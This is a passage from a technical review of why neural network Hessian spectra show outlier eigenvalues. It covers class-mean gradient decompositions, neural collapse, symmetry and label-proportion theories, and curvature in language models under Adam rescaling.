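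The explanation based on wrong labels can also be stated in terms of ordinary gradients. For every example, the extended gradients multiplied by their probabilities add up to zero, so the weighted gradients for the wrong labels cancel the one for the true label. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, use this to show that Papyan's class means span the same subspace as ordinary class gradients in which each example is weighted by the probability of its correct class.

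### Removing one part at a time

Papyan tests which part produces which feature of the spectrum with a procedure he calls a knockout:

1. Choose a visible feature of the spectrum, such as the ten isolated eigenvalues.
2. Compute the part that might produce it, such as the between-class part.
3. Remove that part, either by subtracting it or by projecting out every direction it spans.
4. Estimate the spectrum again. If the feature has vanished and the rest has stayed, attribute the feature to that part.

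His comparison of the two parts of the Hessian, G and E, in the MNIST-trained VGG11 was a knockout of this kind. Removing G eliminated the outliers, while removing E left them in place and shrank the bulk, though much less on test images than on training images.

To separate the parts of G, Papyan used a VGG11 trained on only 136 CIFAR-10 images per class and plotted the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which makes small groups visible. Subtracting the between-class part removed the ten outliers, subtracting the within-class part removed the main bulk of G, and subtracting the cross-class part removed a sparse third group. Subtracting the true-label part had no clear effect. The main bulk of G is not the main bulk of the Hessian, most of which came from E in the MNIST network.

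The third group lay at smaller eigenvalues than the main bulk of G, but in Papyan's schematic spectrum it lies between the bulk and the largest outliers. So the roughly C² "smaller outliers" of the schematic need not be outliers in a particular network, although the class structure that produces them is still there.

Knockouts are limited as evidence about causes because projecting out any subspace that contains the top eigenvectors removes the outliers, whatever the subspace represents. Subtraction is a stricter test because the subtracted part must also have the right size. Predicting the outliers without looking at the spectrum is stricter still, and Papyan did this in 2019. He computed the 10 × 10 matrix of inner products between the ten class means and compared its eigenvalues, suitably scaled, with the top ten eigenvalues of G. He covered three architectures and three datasets, each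 with 20 training set sizes. The predictions were usually close and somewhat low. They cannot be too high because the other parts of G can only add curvature.

Liao and Kyrillidis checked the directions of the outliers, whereas the check above covers their sizes. They took the ordinary average gradient of each class and subtracted the average over all classes. With ten classes, the resulting vectors span nine dimensions. They measured the overlap between this subspace and the span of the top nine Hessian eigenvectors, on a scale where 1 means that the two coincide. Two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a large network's parameter space would score almost 0.

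The overlap stayed close to 1 in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and in a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It was only about 0.6 in a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, which also lacked a clear gap between the top eigenvalues and the bulk. Class averages therefore account for much of the top subspace in that network but leave a substantial part unexplained. The two convolutional networks differed in both depth and normalization, so comparing them cannot show which change lowered the overlap. Liao and Kyrillidis also leave open why class gradients identify the top subspace so well in the other two networks.

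Papyan's account offers an explanation for the effect of batch normalization on the outliers. He attributes the largest outlier to the average of the gradients' class means, and the other C − 1 to the differences between classes. Batch normalization subtracts the overall mean from a layer's signals, which shrinks the class means of the gradients and moves the outliers toward the bulk. On this account, the class means remain in the network even when no eigenvalue is separate from the bulk.

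### Outliers in a model with no hidden layer

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, give a model simple enough to solve by hand. It is a softmax classifier with two classes and no hidden layer. Each logit is the inner product of the input with one list of weights, θ₁ or θ₂. Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions, so that the model has 200 parameters. Every example of class 1 sits at a point μ₁ and every example of class 2 at a point μ₂, and these two centres are perpendicular and have length 1. With equally many examples in each class, the loss is

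L = ½ log(1 + e^{(θ₂−θ₁)·μ₁}) + ½ log(1 + e^{(θ₁−θ₂)·μ₂}).

The loss depends on the 200 parameters only through two numbers, (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₂. Adding the same vector to θ₁ and θ₂ changes neither number, which gives 100 flat directions. Changing θ₁ − θ₂ in a direction perpendicular to both μ₁ and μ₂ also changes neither, which gives another 98. The Hessian therefore has 198 eigenvalues of exactly zero.

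The two remaining eigenvectors are (μ₁, −μ₁) and (μ₂, −μ₂). A step along the first adds a multiple of μ₁ to θ₁ and subtracts it from θ₂, which separates the two logits on examples of class 1. The first eigenvector's eigenvalue is q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class on those examples. This eigenvalue shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, and late in training it falls roughly as 1/(learning rate × number of steps).

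In this model, the logits are linear in the parameters, so E is zero. All examples of a class are identical, so the within-class part is zero too. Only the two class means of the gradients remain, and they point along the two eigenvectors. The training gradient also lies in their span, though in this model it could not lie anywhere else. Two classes can give two outliers even when the softmax curvature has rank 1, because each class contributes one direction and the two directions differ when the inputs differ.

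Gur-Ari and colleagues report that a little scatter around the centres makes some of the zero eigenvalues small but nonzero, which produces a bulk. With k classes, the Hessian has k(k − 1) nontrivial directions, and k of them dominate after training.

Papyan solved a related model for any number of classes. Its inputs are class centres plus random noise, again with no hidden layer, and he assumes that the classifier spreads a fixed probability of error evenly over the wrong classes. For ten classes, 100 input dimensions, an error probability of 0.1 and centres at ten times the noise level in each dimension, his formulas give these eigenvalues for the expected G:

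| Number of eigenvalues | Size |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 |
| 80 | 0.13 |
| 810 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0 |

The classifier has no hidden layers, yet its spectrum has ten outliers, an intermediate group and a bulk. A spectrum with about C outliers is therefore not evidence of internal mechanisms on its own. Outliers in a deep network could have additional causes, so the next step is to change the labels or the network and see which changes affect the outliers.

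### What the outliers follow

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained a network to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. The images still formed ten natural groups, but the Hessian had two large eigenvalues instead of ten. In another experiment, they shuffled the ten labels at random, so the labels were unrelated to the digits' shapes. The network could still memorize the training set, and ten large eigenvalues appeared. The number of outliers therefore followed the number of labels, whether or not the labels matched anything in the images. These experiments are better evidence about causes than the knockouts because they change the training and not just the algebra afterwards.

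Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent Properties of the Local Geometry of Neural Loss Landscapes*, built a random model that uses neither images nor a network. They gave each of ten logits a random average gradient in 1,000 dimensions, added random noise for each of 300 imaginary examples, and drew the logit values at random too. The resulting matrix had a bulk and nine outliers, or ten if the average gradients differed in length.

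The model assumes that the gradients of one logit are similar across examples. Fort and Ganguli found this similarity in real networks with several architectures and datasets, even before training. *Pathological Spectra of the Fisher Information Metric and Its Variants in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) shows that very wide networks with random weights already have a few outliers in the Fisher matrix, which equals G for softmax with cross-entropy. Some outliers therefore exist before a network has learned any mechanism.

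Papyan found in 2019 that, in networks trained on ImageNet, the cross-class means of the gradients clustered by assumed label early in training and by true class later. The change came around epoch 10 of 350 in a VGG16 and around epoch 18 of 350 in a ResNet-50.

Fort and Ganguli's observation suggests why. At the start of training, the probabilities are nearly equal, so the slope p − y depends almost entirely on the assumed label. Once the network is confident that a picture shows a cat, the slope for the cat logit is near +1 under every wrong label, so all wrong-label gradients for cats share a large component, the gradient of the cat logit. If each logit's gradient is similar across examples, sharper output probabilities are enough to regroup the cross-class means, with no change inside the network.

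Labels and output statistics are therefore enough to explain the number of outliers and part of their development. This counts heavily against the simplest form of the second premise, which infers internal mechanisms from the number of outliers, but it leaves open what the outlier directions contain.

### Learned features in the class means

A fully connected layer with weight matrix W receives features h, the activations of the previous layer, and computes Wh. The backpropagated error δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of Wh. The gradient for W is then δhᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is δⱼhₖ. Each example's gradient therefore encodes which features were active and how the layer's output should change to reduce the loss.

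If features and errors vary independently within a class, the class's mean gradient is its average error times its average features. Papyan tested this approximation against K-FAC on networks with eight fully connected layers. K-FAC, which approximates a layer's curvature by multiplying statistics of its inputs by statistics of its errors, both pooled over all classes, put the outliers in the wrong places. Papyan's variant multiplies the statistics within each class before averaging, and it matched the actual eigenvalues much better in the deeper layers. On CIFAR-10 the match was almost perfect in the last two layers, but in the second layer it was as poor as K-FAC's. The product form is well supported for late layers but doubtful for early ones. The test compared eigenvalues, which can match even when the eigenvectors differ.

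*Dissecting Hessian* (2020) provides some evidence on the eigenvectors. It computes the Hessian of one layer at a time and reshapes each top eigenvector to match the layer's weight matrix. The resulting matrix is close to rank 1, so it is nearly the product of one input pattern and one output pattern. A step along such a direction therefore changes how strongly the layer responds to one pattern of features.

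Outlier directions also extend beyond the output layer. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the top eigenvector had nonzero entries throughout the network. The largest entries were in the last layer, but they were only about four times the size of typical entries in the first layer, which has 78 times as many weights. This makes it hard to maintain the strictest version of the label reading, in which the outliers describe only the output layer.

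Since the features in hidden layers are learned, their class means must contain information about what the network has learned. Papyan's measurements show that, from layer to layer, these means move further apart relative to the variation within each class and become closer to perpendicular to one another. The backpropagated errors, by contrast, lose class structure as they travel from the output toward the input. The labels can explain why there are about ten outlier directions, but the entries of those directions depend on the network's features.

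Moving the weights along these directions affects whole classes, as expected. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) moved the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which had eight clear outliers and a borderline ninth. A small step along the top eigenvector improved accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs and reduced it on planes and horses. Combining several such steps raised accuracy on cats by 7.5 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Because these directions each affect several classes, "one outlier per class" describes the number of outliers better than their effects.

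Papyan concludes that researchers should look at class means, layer by layer, instead of Hessian eigenvalues. The Hessian combines features, errors and the residual E, and mixes all the layers together. Anyone with the labels can compute the class means directly, so the eigenvectors add little where they agree with those means.

Averaging is the larger problem for finding functional units. Suppose a network recognizes half of all cats by their ears and the other half by their whiskers, through separate weights. If the two sets of gradients were perpendicular and equally long, G would have two equally large eigenvalues for cats, and the two mechanisms could appear as two outliers. But when two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. The computation could return ears and whiskers separately or any two perpendicular mixtures of them,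 and we could not tell from the spectrum which pair matched the mechanisms. Measured networks have only about one outlier per class, so the gradients within a class must have much more in common than in this example. The clearest case is the even–odd network, where each of the two classes contained five different digits, but whatever the network did differently for a 2 and a 4 produced no large eigenvalue of its own.

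## Neural collapse, symmetry and label proportions as explanations

Class averages of gradients account for most of the outliers, but they don't explain why gradients within a class are so alike. Three recent theories are attempts to derive the pattern from general properties of the task instead of from a measured spectrum. Each is relevant to the second premise, that the outliers arise from the network's internal computation, because we can infer from it whether two networks that produce the same outputs through different internal computations would have different outliers.

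### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described a state that classifiers approach late in training and named it neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the features of all examples of a class shrink to their class mean. Measured from their common average, the means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, so three means point 120 degrees apart and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Later work found the same tendency in earlier layers. For squared loss, a layer is fully collapsed if it meets three conditions:

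1. Every example of a class has the same features.
2. The class means are perpendicular to one another and equally long.
3. Each row of the layer's weight matrix is a weighted sum of the class means.

Garrod and Keating, in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, argue that this collapse is the source of the outliers. Their network has an early part, which turns each image into a list of features, and D further layers, which turn the features into K outputs, one per class. They assume that the early part can produce any features, so training amounts to choosing the features directly, as if they were weights. In this deep unconstrained feature model, training minimizes the squared error on the labels plus a penalty, of strength ρ, on the squared size of the weights and features. The problem no longer depends on the images, only on K, D, ρ, the layer width and the number N of examples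 per class.

If the layers are linear and at least K units wide, and the penalty is weak enough, every global minimum is fully collapsed. To find the curvature of one hidden layer of the stack at such a minimum, let a_c and b_c be the unit vectors along the mean features of class c as they enter and leave the layer. Let A be the product of all later weight matrices. A step Δ in the layer's weights changes the output for features h by AΔh, and the curvature along Δ is the average of |AΔh|² over all examples.

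Take the step Δ = b_dog a_catᵀ. Features of every other class are perpendicular to a_cat, so the step affects only cats, and for cats it adds some of the pattern that the layer normally produces for dogs. There are K² steps of this kind, one for each ordered pair of classes, including a class paired with itself. All of them are eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue,

λ = (1/K) · N^(−1/(D+1)) · s^(2D/(D+1)),

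and every direction perpendicular to them is exactly flat. Here s is the output for the correct class, which the penalty keeps slightly below 1. It is the larger solution of 1 = s + KρN^(1/(D+1)) s^(−(D−1)/(D+1)). With ten classes, 5,000 examples per class, four layers and a negligible penalty, the layer has 100 eigenvalues of about 0.018.

The number 100 matches the 10 larger and 90 smaller outliers in Papyan's schematic spectrum. The model's outliers do not split into two groups by size, which Garrod and Keating attribute to the squared loss. The smaller group does appear when they treat cross-entropy in an appendix.

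Because the eigenvalues are equal, collapse determines only the space that the 100 class-pair directions span, not the individual directions. Garrod and Keating tested the prediction by multiplying each predicted direction v by the layer's Hessian and checking whether the result still pointed along v. If the eigenvalues were equal, any mixture of the predicted directions would also pass this test, so it would not identify the individual directions either.

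They ran this test on MNIST, using a ResNet-20 to produce the features, followed by several fully connected layers. With linear layers and the model's own penalty, the alignment came close to 1, and 100 outliers emerged early in training and then moved closer together. With ReLU layers and an ordinary weight penalty, the pattern was similar but noisier. Full collapse is not the global optimum for ReLU layers, but Garrod and Keating prove that the best collapsed solutions have the same layer Hessians as in the linear case.

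This is good evidence about late layers, but weaker evidence about the whole network. The theorem for the full Hessian assumes that the number of collapsed layers grows without limit while the early part keeps a fixed depth, that the blocks of the Hessian stay on the same scale, and that the penalty shrinks as layers are added. In that limit, the early part's curvature becomes a negligible share of the whole. But the early part turns pixels into features, so most of the network's functional units would have to be there.

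In this model, two networks with different early parts would have the same outlier eigenvalues once both had collapsed, because the formula doesn't depend on how either network recognizes a cat. Their eigenvectors would differ only because the same arrangement of class means was oriented differently in each network.

Collapse cannot be the only source of outliers, however, since the random networks that Karakida and colleagues studied have a few without any training.

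### A symmetric network nearby

Arjevani instead starts from the fact that the task's classes are nearly interchangeable. A 3 × 3 matrix with 3 in each diagonal entry and 1 everywhere else shows how interchangeability produces repeated eigenvalues. Reordering the coordinates leaves the matrix unchanged, and its eigenvalues are 5, 2 and 2. The repeated eigenvalue belongs to all vectors whose entries sum to zero. With K interchangeable coordinates, it would occur K − 1 times. Changing the diagonal to 3.1, 3 and 2.9 breaks the symmetry. The single eigenvalue stays at about 5, but the pair splits into 2.06 and 1.94.

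Arjevani applies this to data like the Gaussian clusters that Sagun and colleagues used. The K cluster centres lie in random directions, so the classes are not exactly interchangeable. He replaces the centres with the nearest set of perpendicular centres and adjusts the network to match, giving an exactly symmetric reference configuration. One of the Hessian's large eigenvalues at this configuration occurs K − 1 times. Returning to the original centres splits it into K − 1 separate outliers.

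With 15 clusters, his network without biases has 1,800 weights. At the reference, 960 directions are exactly flat. Of the other 840 eigenvalues, only 29 belong to groups that stay away from zero as K grows, and the rest shrink at least as fast as 1/K. These figures are for a network built by hand to make the best possible predictions, and they don't assume infinite width.

The Hessian has this symmetry, though it may not be visible in the weights. For example, if the data form two clouds of points centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data unchanged. For the solutions that Arjevani studies, a change to the first-layer weights therefore has the same curvature as that change with its two columns swapped, even if no reordering of units maps the network's weights to themselves.

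This example is also relevant to the two outliers in the two-cloud networks of 2016, which the redundancy of softmax could not explain. In Arjevani's account, the Hessian eigenvalues of a reference network with a restricted output bias come in equal pairs, and restoring the full bias splits the largest pair into the two outliers. He finds the same pattern with squared error and with cross-entropy.

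He objects to earlier theories because of what they leave unexplained. Random-matrix theories treat the Hessian as a draw from a family of random matrices, usually in the limit of very large size. But the same pattern appears in networks with a few dozen weights, and a random family does not explain what organizes the spectrum of one particular network.

Besides the failure of the rank argument when data are plentiful, Gauss–Newton accounts have two other gaps. They omit the remainder R, which can matter away from the best solutions. Splitting G into class averages, as Papyan did, describes a measured spectrum but doesn't derive it from the task. G is still relevant, because at the minima Arjevani analyses in detail, R averages to zero and the Hessian equals G. The disagreement is therefore about why G has its structure.

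His regression example is harder to explain with class-based theories. The inputs are d independent normal numbers, and the target is the sum of the positive ones. The task has one output and no classes, yet the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. For d = 10, a network with two hidden layers of ten units has 231 parameters. At the minima he studies, 120 directions are flat, and symmetry divides the other 111 eigenvalues into one group of 36, one of 35, four of 9, and four single values. In a version without biases, the largest eigenvalue grows as d² and the other outliers as d, while the eigenvalues in the two largest groups stay bounded.

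The task has d obvious functional units, since each input number needs its own test for whether it is positive. The number of outliers grows with d, but the eigenvectors do not have to match the individual units. In the 3 × 3 matrix above, (1, 0, 0) is not an eigenvector, because multiplying it by the matrix gives (3, 1, 1). The eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1) and vectors whose entries sum to zero, and each of these involves at least two coordinates. So when interchangeable units affect one another's curvature, the eigenvectors mix them together.

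Arjevani also gives an exact example of different weights computing the same function. He finds every bias-free network with two units in each hidden layer that classifies the two clouds as well as possible. Apart from reordering and rescaling, the first layer is always the same, with one unit active on each side of the boundary. The second layer can keep the two signals separate, or it can mix them if the last layer undoes the mixing.

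All these networks have twelve weights, eight flat directions and four positive eigenvalues. When the signals stay separate, the four eigenvalues form two equal pairs. Mixing the signals can make one pair unequal. For example, if each second-layer unit adds half of the other signal to its own, that pair changes from 8 and 8 to 38.5 and 34.5, in the same units. The internal arrangement therefore affects the sizes of the positive eigenvalues here, but not their number. Adam, a common training algorithm, consistently found solutions with separate signals, which have lower curvature.

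The checks on trained networks are narrower than the theory. Arjevani trained a three-layer network on MNIST and examined the Hessian of the last layer and of the last two. Permuting the ten classes was only an approximate symmetry of the hidden features. The eigenvalues formed narrow bands when he measured length in parameter space in a way that respected this symmetry, but looser clusters under the ordinary measure. This dependence on the measure of length is another reason not to infer a mechanism from the exact size of an eigenvalue.

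### The share of the largest class

Neither theory covers classes of unequal size in much detail. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, study such classes in linear networks with squared loss, using the Gauss–Newton approximation. Their exact results require whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction. For networks with more than two layers, they also assume that neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning that the layers have the same singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) and that these directions line up from one layer to the next.

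For two layers, each eigenvalue is then the input scale times σᵢ² + σⱼ², where σᵢ is a singular value of the first weight matrix and σⱼ one of the second. With D balanced layers, the sum becomes (σᵢ^(2D) − σⱼ^(2D))/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²), or Dσ^(2(D−1)) when the two singular values are equal. If the network fits the labels exactly, the labels determine the singular values, and the largest eigenvalue, known as the sharpness, is

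sharpness = D · (input scale)^(1/D) · (share of the largest class)^(1−1/D).

The class shares enter through the label matrix Y, which has one row per example, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0s elsewhere. YᵀY is a diagonal matrix of class counts, so the squared singular values of Y, divided by the number of examples, are the class shares.

Suppose there are ten classes, two balanced layers and an input scale of 1. The ten input patterns that the network uses and its ten outputs form 100 pairs, with these eigenvalues:

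| Labels | Eigenvalues of the 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| Ten classes with 10% each | 100 of 0.63 |
| One class with 50%, nine with 5.6% each | 1 of 1.41, 18 of 0.94, 81 of 0.47 |

Changing only the label proportions more than doubles the sharpness and splits one group of eigenvalues into three. The effect is stronger with four layers, where the sharpness rises from 0.71 to 2.38. A researcher who found the second spectrum in a trained network might mistakenly attribute the isolated eigenvalue to a dominant mechanism rather than to the most common label.

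Singh and colleagues also conclude that the number of nonzero eigenvalues in a deep balanced network is at most the square of its narrowest layer's width, which would be 100 here. This bound is too low when some input directions have no effect on the network's output. Setting σⱼ = 0 in their formula for such a direction still leaves σᵢ², or 0.32 in the example with equal classes. The weights applied to these directions have curvature because changing them would alter the output. The error does not affect the sharpness formula.

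In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the predicted top ten eigenvalues came closer to the measured ones as training went on. Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions one at a time. When they started from standard, unbalanced weights, sharpness still rose with the share of the largest class. This roughly held when they also added a smooth nonlinearity (Tanh), but the relation broke down immediately with raw instead of whitened inputs. The formula shows that label proportions can set the sharpness, but it does not predict sharpness reliably in practice, because image classifiers do not normally receive fully whitened inputs.

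Under this theory, two balanced networks of equal depth that fit the same data exactly must have the same eigenvalues. If the networks aren't balanced, their eigenvalues can differ, though the reason may have little to do with mechanisms. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again computes the same function as one that multiplies by 2 and then by ½. With an input scale of 1, the first has a sharpness of 2 and the second has a sharpness of 4.25.

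### Measurements that would separate the theories

On ordinary benchmarks with equally common classes, all three theories tie the number of outliers to the number of classes, so counting outliers again would not decide between them. They differ more clearly on whether collapse is necessary for outliers. Arjevani's clusters overlap, and his hand-built network passes the variation within clusters through to its outputs, so its features do not collapse, yet it still has outliers. Together with the regression case, this counts against collapse as a necessary cause.

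His analysis of a simple unconstrained feature model suggests how the two accounts fit together. The curvature has the class symmetry at every global minimum of that model, whether or not the features have collapsed. The symmetry is fully compatible with the ordinary measure of length only if the features have collapsed and the class means have equal lengths. The symmetry would then explain why a group of eigenvalues exists, and collapse would make the eigenvalues within it equal.

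A cleaner test would vary the similarity between classes. One could train networks with squared loss on equally common clusters, move two of the cluster centres closer together, and track how far the features have collapsed. If Garrod and Keating are right, the outliers of a late layer should become equal again once its features have collapsed, because collapse removes the original distances between the centres. If the outliers stayed unequal in a fully collapsed layer, some other asymmetry in the task or network would have to explain the difference.

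The formulas also differ in how they depend on the amount of data. With a negligible penalty and four layers, doubling the examples per class lowers the eigenvalue in the unconstrained feature model by 13%. In the balanced linear networks of Singh and colleagues, more data of the same kind leaves the sharpness unchanged. The difference comes from the penalty on free features, which makes each example's features smaller as examples are added, whereas real inputs have a fixed size. Training a real network on different amounts of data would therefore show which description of the features fits it better.

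Layers that have not yet collapsed would be the most informative place to look for functional units. In the network that sorted digits into even and odd, a fully collapsed layer would have at most four nonzero eigenvalues, because there are two outputs and two class means. If an earlier layer still gave each of the ten digits its own direction, and the layers after it were linear, the same formula would allow up to twenty. Measuring the Hessian one layer at a time would show whether these extra eigenvalues exist and at which layer they disappear. They would be evidence that the network internally makes distinctions that are absent from the labels.

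## Outliers in language models and the layers they occupy

Measuring curvature one layer at a time shows which layer's weights an outlier direction changes, but not what makes its eigenvalue large. An outlier direction in the output layer can depend on features that earlier layers learned, and one in a middle layer can have a large eigenvalue because of the labels. So an outlier in a layer does not prove that the layer contains a corresponding mechanism.

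An outlier's eigenvector has length 1, so its squared entries add up to 1, and the sum of the squared entries for one layer's weights is that layer's share of the eigenvector. Finding what causes an outlier is harder than locating it, but language models help because they have thousands of classes instead of ten.

### One large eigenvalue per token

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, so it is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues used quadratics to approximate the loss of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Its 12 layers have 150 million parameters in total, and the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into logits have about 18 million more. They trained it on 3 billion tokens of web text with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With the 50,257-token vocabulary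 of GPT-2, an older model, those two matrices would have held 40% of the parameters, a far larger share than in large models.

Separate language models were trained with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 text sequences, and 1,200 iterations of the Lanczos algorithm were run on each. With batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum splits near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors before the split lie mostly in the unembedding layer, the matrix that produces the logits, although it has only 5% of the parameters.

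The eigenvalues after the split form a long tail that follows a power law. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, an eigenvalue ten times further down the list is about nine times smaller. Each tenfold stretch of the tail therefore adds slightly more total curvature than the one before, so the tail is not negligible. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also reports power laws in language models.

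The tail directions are spread across layer types roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count, as a random direction would be. This is weaker evidence against localized mechanisms than it seems, because with 1,200 rounds for 168 million eigenvalues, each approximate eigenvector in the tail blends many true ones. A blend can spread evenly over the network even if each true eigenvector lies in a single layer.

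A short calculation suggests why the split falls near the vocabulary size. The unembedding layer has one row of 1,024 weights per token, and a token's logit is the inner product of its row with the features h. For a step in a direction u that changes only the row of token c, the Gauss–Newton curvature is the average over all positions in the text of

p_c(1 − p_c)(u·h)²,

where p_c is the probability the model gives to c. The curvature is largest when u points along the features that positions where c is plausible have in common. If one direction dominates those features, as it would under neural collapse, each row contributes one large eigenvalue, and 8,192 rows contribute about 8,192. Meterez and colleagues also connect these eigenvalues to neural collapse.

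This argument treats the rows separately, which is easier to justify when there are many classes. If all V tokens are equally probable, the term that couples two rows is 1/(V − 1) the size of the term for a single row. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a randomly initialized network with 500 classes and eight hidden units, where the Hessian within each layer is nearly block-diagonal, with one block per hidden unit or class.

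If the calculation is right, vocabulary size determines the number of outliers, and their sizes depend largely on how often each token is plausible. Other things being equal, a token that is plausible at one position in 100 would have 100 times the curvature of one that is plausible at one in 10,000. As in image classifiers, the features would determine the outlier directions but not their number. However, all the runs used the same vocabulary. Training the same network with a vocabulary of 4,096 or 16,384 tokens would test whether the split moves with vocabulary size.

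### Raw and rescaled curvature

With batches of 1,024, the split disappears and a different kind of outlier appears. Both changes are related to the training algorithm, Adam, which keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by √ν plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. To measure the curvature that matters for Adam's stability, Meterez and colleagues put these divisors on the diagonal of a matrix P and compute the eigenvalues of P⁻¹H as well as those of the raw Hessian H.

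P⁻¹H has the same eigenvalues as P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), which is the Hessian of the same loss after changing the units of each weight. In the two-parameter valley with eigenvalues 100 and 1, dividing them by 100 and 1 respectively would make both equal 1. This would remove the outlier, although the network would still compute the same outputs from the same weights.

Meterez and colleagues use this effect to explain why the split disappears. With small batches, ν is roughly proportional to a weight's curvature, so dividing by √ν leaves the square root of that curvature. Two tokens with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001 would then have rescaled curvatures of 1 and 0.01. With very large batches, √ν itself follows the curvature, so dividing by it can remove the difference completely. This requires the unembedding layer's curvature to line up with individual weights, which they expect under neural collapse.

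The new outliers include both positive and negative eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors lie entirely in the first matrix of the MLP, a small network inside each transformer layer. This matrix determines when each of the MLP's neurons activates. The negative outliers must come from the remainder R, because the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix agree at every batch size, so the rescaling seems to turn R's contribution to the curvature into outliers.

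Meterez and colleagues suggest that the outliers come from nearly dead neurons, which almost never activate. The weights that feed such a neuron receive almost no gradient, so ν shrinks toward zero, and dividing by √ν inflates their remaining curvature. Suppose an ordinary weight has a curvature of 1 and a √ν of 0.01, while a weight that feeds a nearly dead neuron has a curvature of 0.001 and a √ν of 0.000001. Rescaling gives 100 for the first and about 1,000 for the second, so the second becomes the outlier despite its smaller curvature.

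Rare tokens have a similar effect. If a token is absent for long enough, ν falls almost to zero for its weights in the input matrix, and its next appearance can cause a huge step. When Meterez and colleagues froze ν and continued training on the quadratic, a single spike made the loss diverge under nearly all settings, so they had to leave out the 1% of sequences with the most extreme rescaled curvature. This makes the dead-neuron explanation plausible, but it remains a hypothesis. Counting how often the neurons in the outlier directions activate would test it directly.

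If the hypothesis is right, the largest rescaled eigenvalues correspond to weights that the network hardly uses, whereas someone looking for functional units would want strong curvature to indicate weights that the network relies on. Some of the weights could belong to specialist neurons that matter only for rare text, but the eigenvalue does not distinguish these from useless neurons.

Even the Hessians that Meterez and colleagues call raw include some rescaling. Their training method gives the hidden layers a learning rate 1,024 times smaller than the base rate, and they build such per-layer multipliers into both versions of the Hessian. The unembedding layer's large share of the top eigenvectors may therefore depend partly on this rescaling.

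### Outliers in each layer's own Hessian

An earlier study of image classifiers seems to contradict the finding that the outliers lie mostly in one layer. In *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020) computed a separate Hessian for each layer by differentiating the loss only with respect to that layer's weights. In almost every layer of a VGG11 with batch normalization and a ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10, they found about ten outliers, which they counted by eye as peaks in smoothed density plots. They inferred that every layer can distinguish between the classes.

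Even if the counts are right, this inference does not follow, because ten logits can produce about ten outliers in a layer that does nothing to separate the classes. By the chain rule, each layer's Gauss–Newton matrix contains the same curvature of the loss in the ten logits, carried back through the later layers. *Dissecting Hessian* proves a version of this for large two-layer networks with random weights and random inputs, which have not learned to discriminate between classes. The loss curves strongly along only about C − 1 directions in the first layer's output, and the second layer's weights determine those directions.

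*Dissecting Hessian* also reports that a layer's own spectrum has a gap after the top eigenvalues at initialization and after training on true labels, but not after training on random labels. A gap in a trained layer may therefore mean that examples of the same class have similar gradients there, which is a weaker conclusion than Sankar and colleagues draw. Gur-Ari and colleagues did find ten large eigenvalues after training on shuffled labels, but they measured the full Hessian of a different network, and those eigenvalues may have come from the last layer.

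*Local Properties of Neural Networks Through the Lens of Layer-wise Hessians* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2025), a later study with a similar name, measures a different quantity. It reports 111 experiments on fully connected networks with up to five layers. Its "local Hessian" contains the second derivatives of the sum of a layer's own outputs, so it doesn't depend on the labels or the later layers. For a ReLU layer, this Hessian is zero wherever it exists, because the outputs are piecewise linear in the layer's weights. The study's results therefore cannot confirm or refute what Sankar and colleagues found.

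Every layer can have outliers even if the top eigenvectors of the full Hessian lie mostly in one layer. Suppose the gradients of one class share a pattern that has length 3 in the last layer and length 1 in an earlier layer. The pattern gives the full Hessian one outlier of 9 + 1 = 10, and 90% of its eigenvector's squared length lies in the last layer. If each layer's Hessian is computed separately, the last layer has an outlier of 9 and the earlier layer has an outlier of 1. Both can look equally prominent if each plot has its own scale. Ten outliers in each of 11 layers may therefore be parts of the same ten directions, not 110 different ones.

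The hidden layers of a language model could also have outliers of this kind. If these outliers are smaller than the 8,192 largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian, they cannot be distinguished from the rest of the tail. Computing a separate Hessian for each hidden layer would reveal them.

A Hessian computed separately for each layer leaves out the curvature that arises when two layers change together. Granziol and Juarev tested how much this matters in Qwen-0.6B, a language model whose parameters they divided into 28 blocks, one per layer. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector and kept the part of the result that belonged to one layer. They then set the vector to zero in all other layers and multiplied again. If the layers did not interact, the two results would be identical. On average, the difference between them was 94% as long as the first result, and their cosine similarity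 (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.31.

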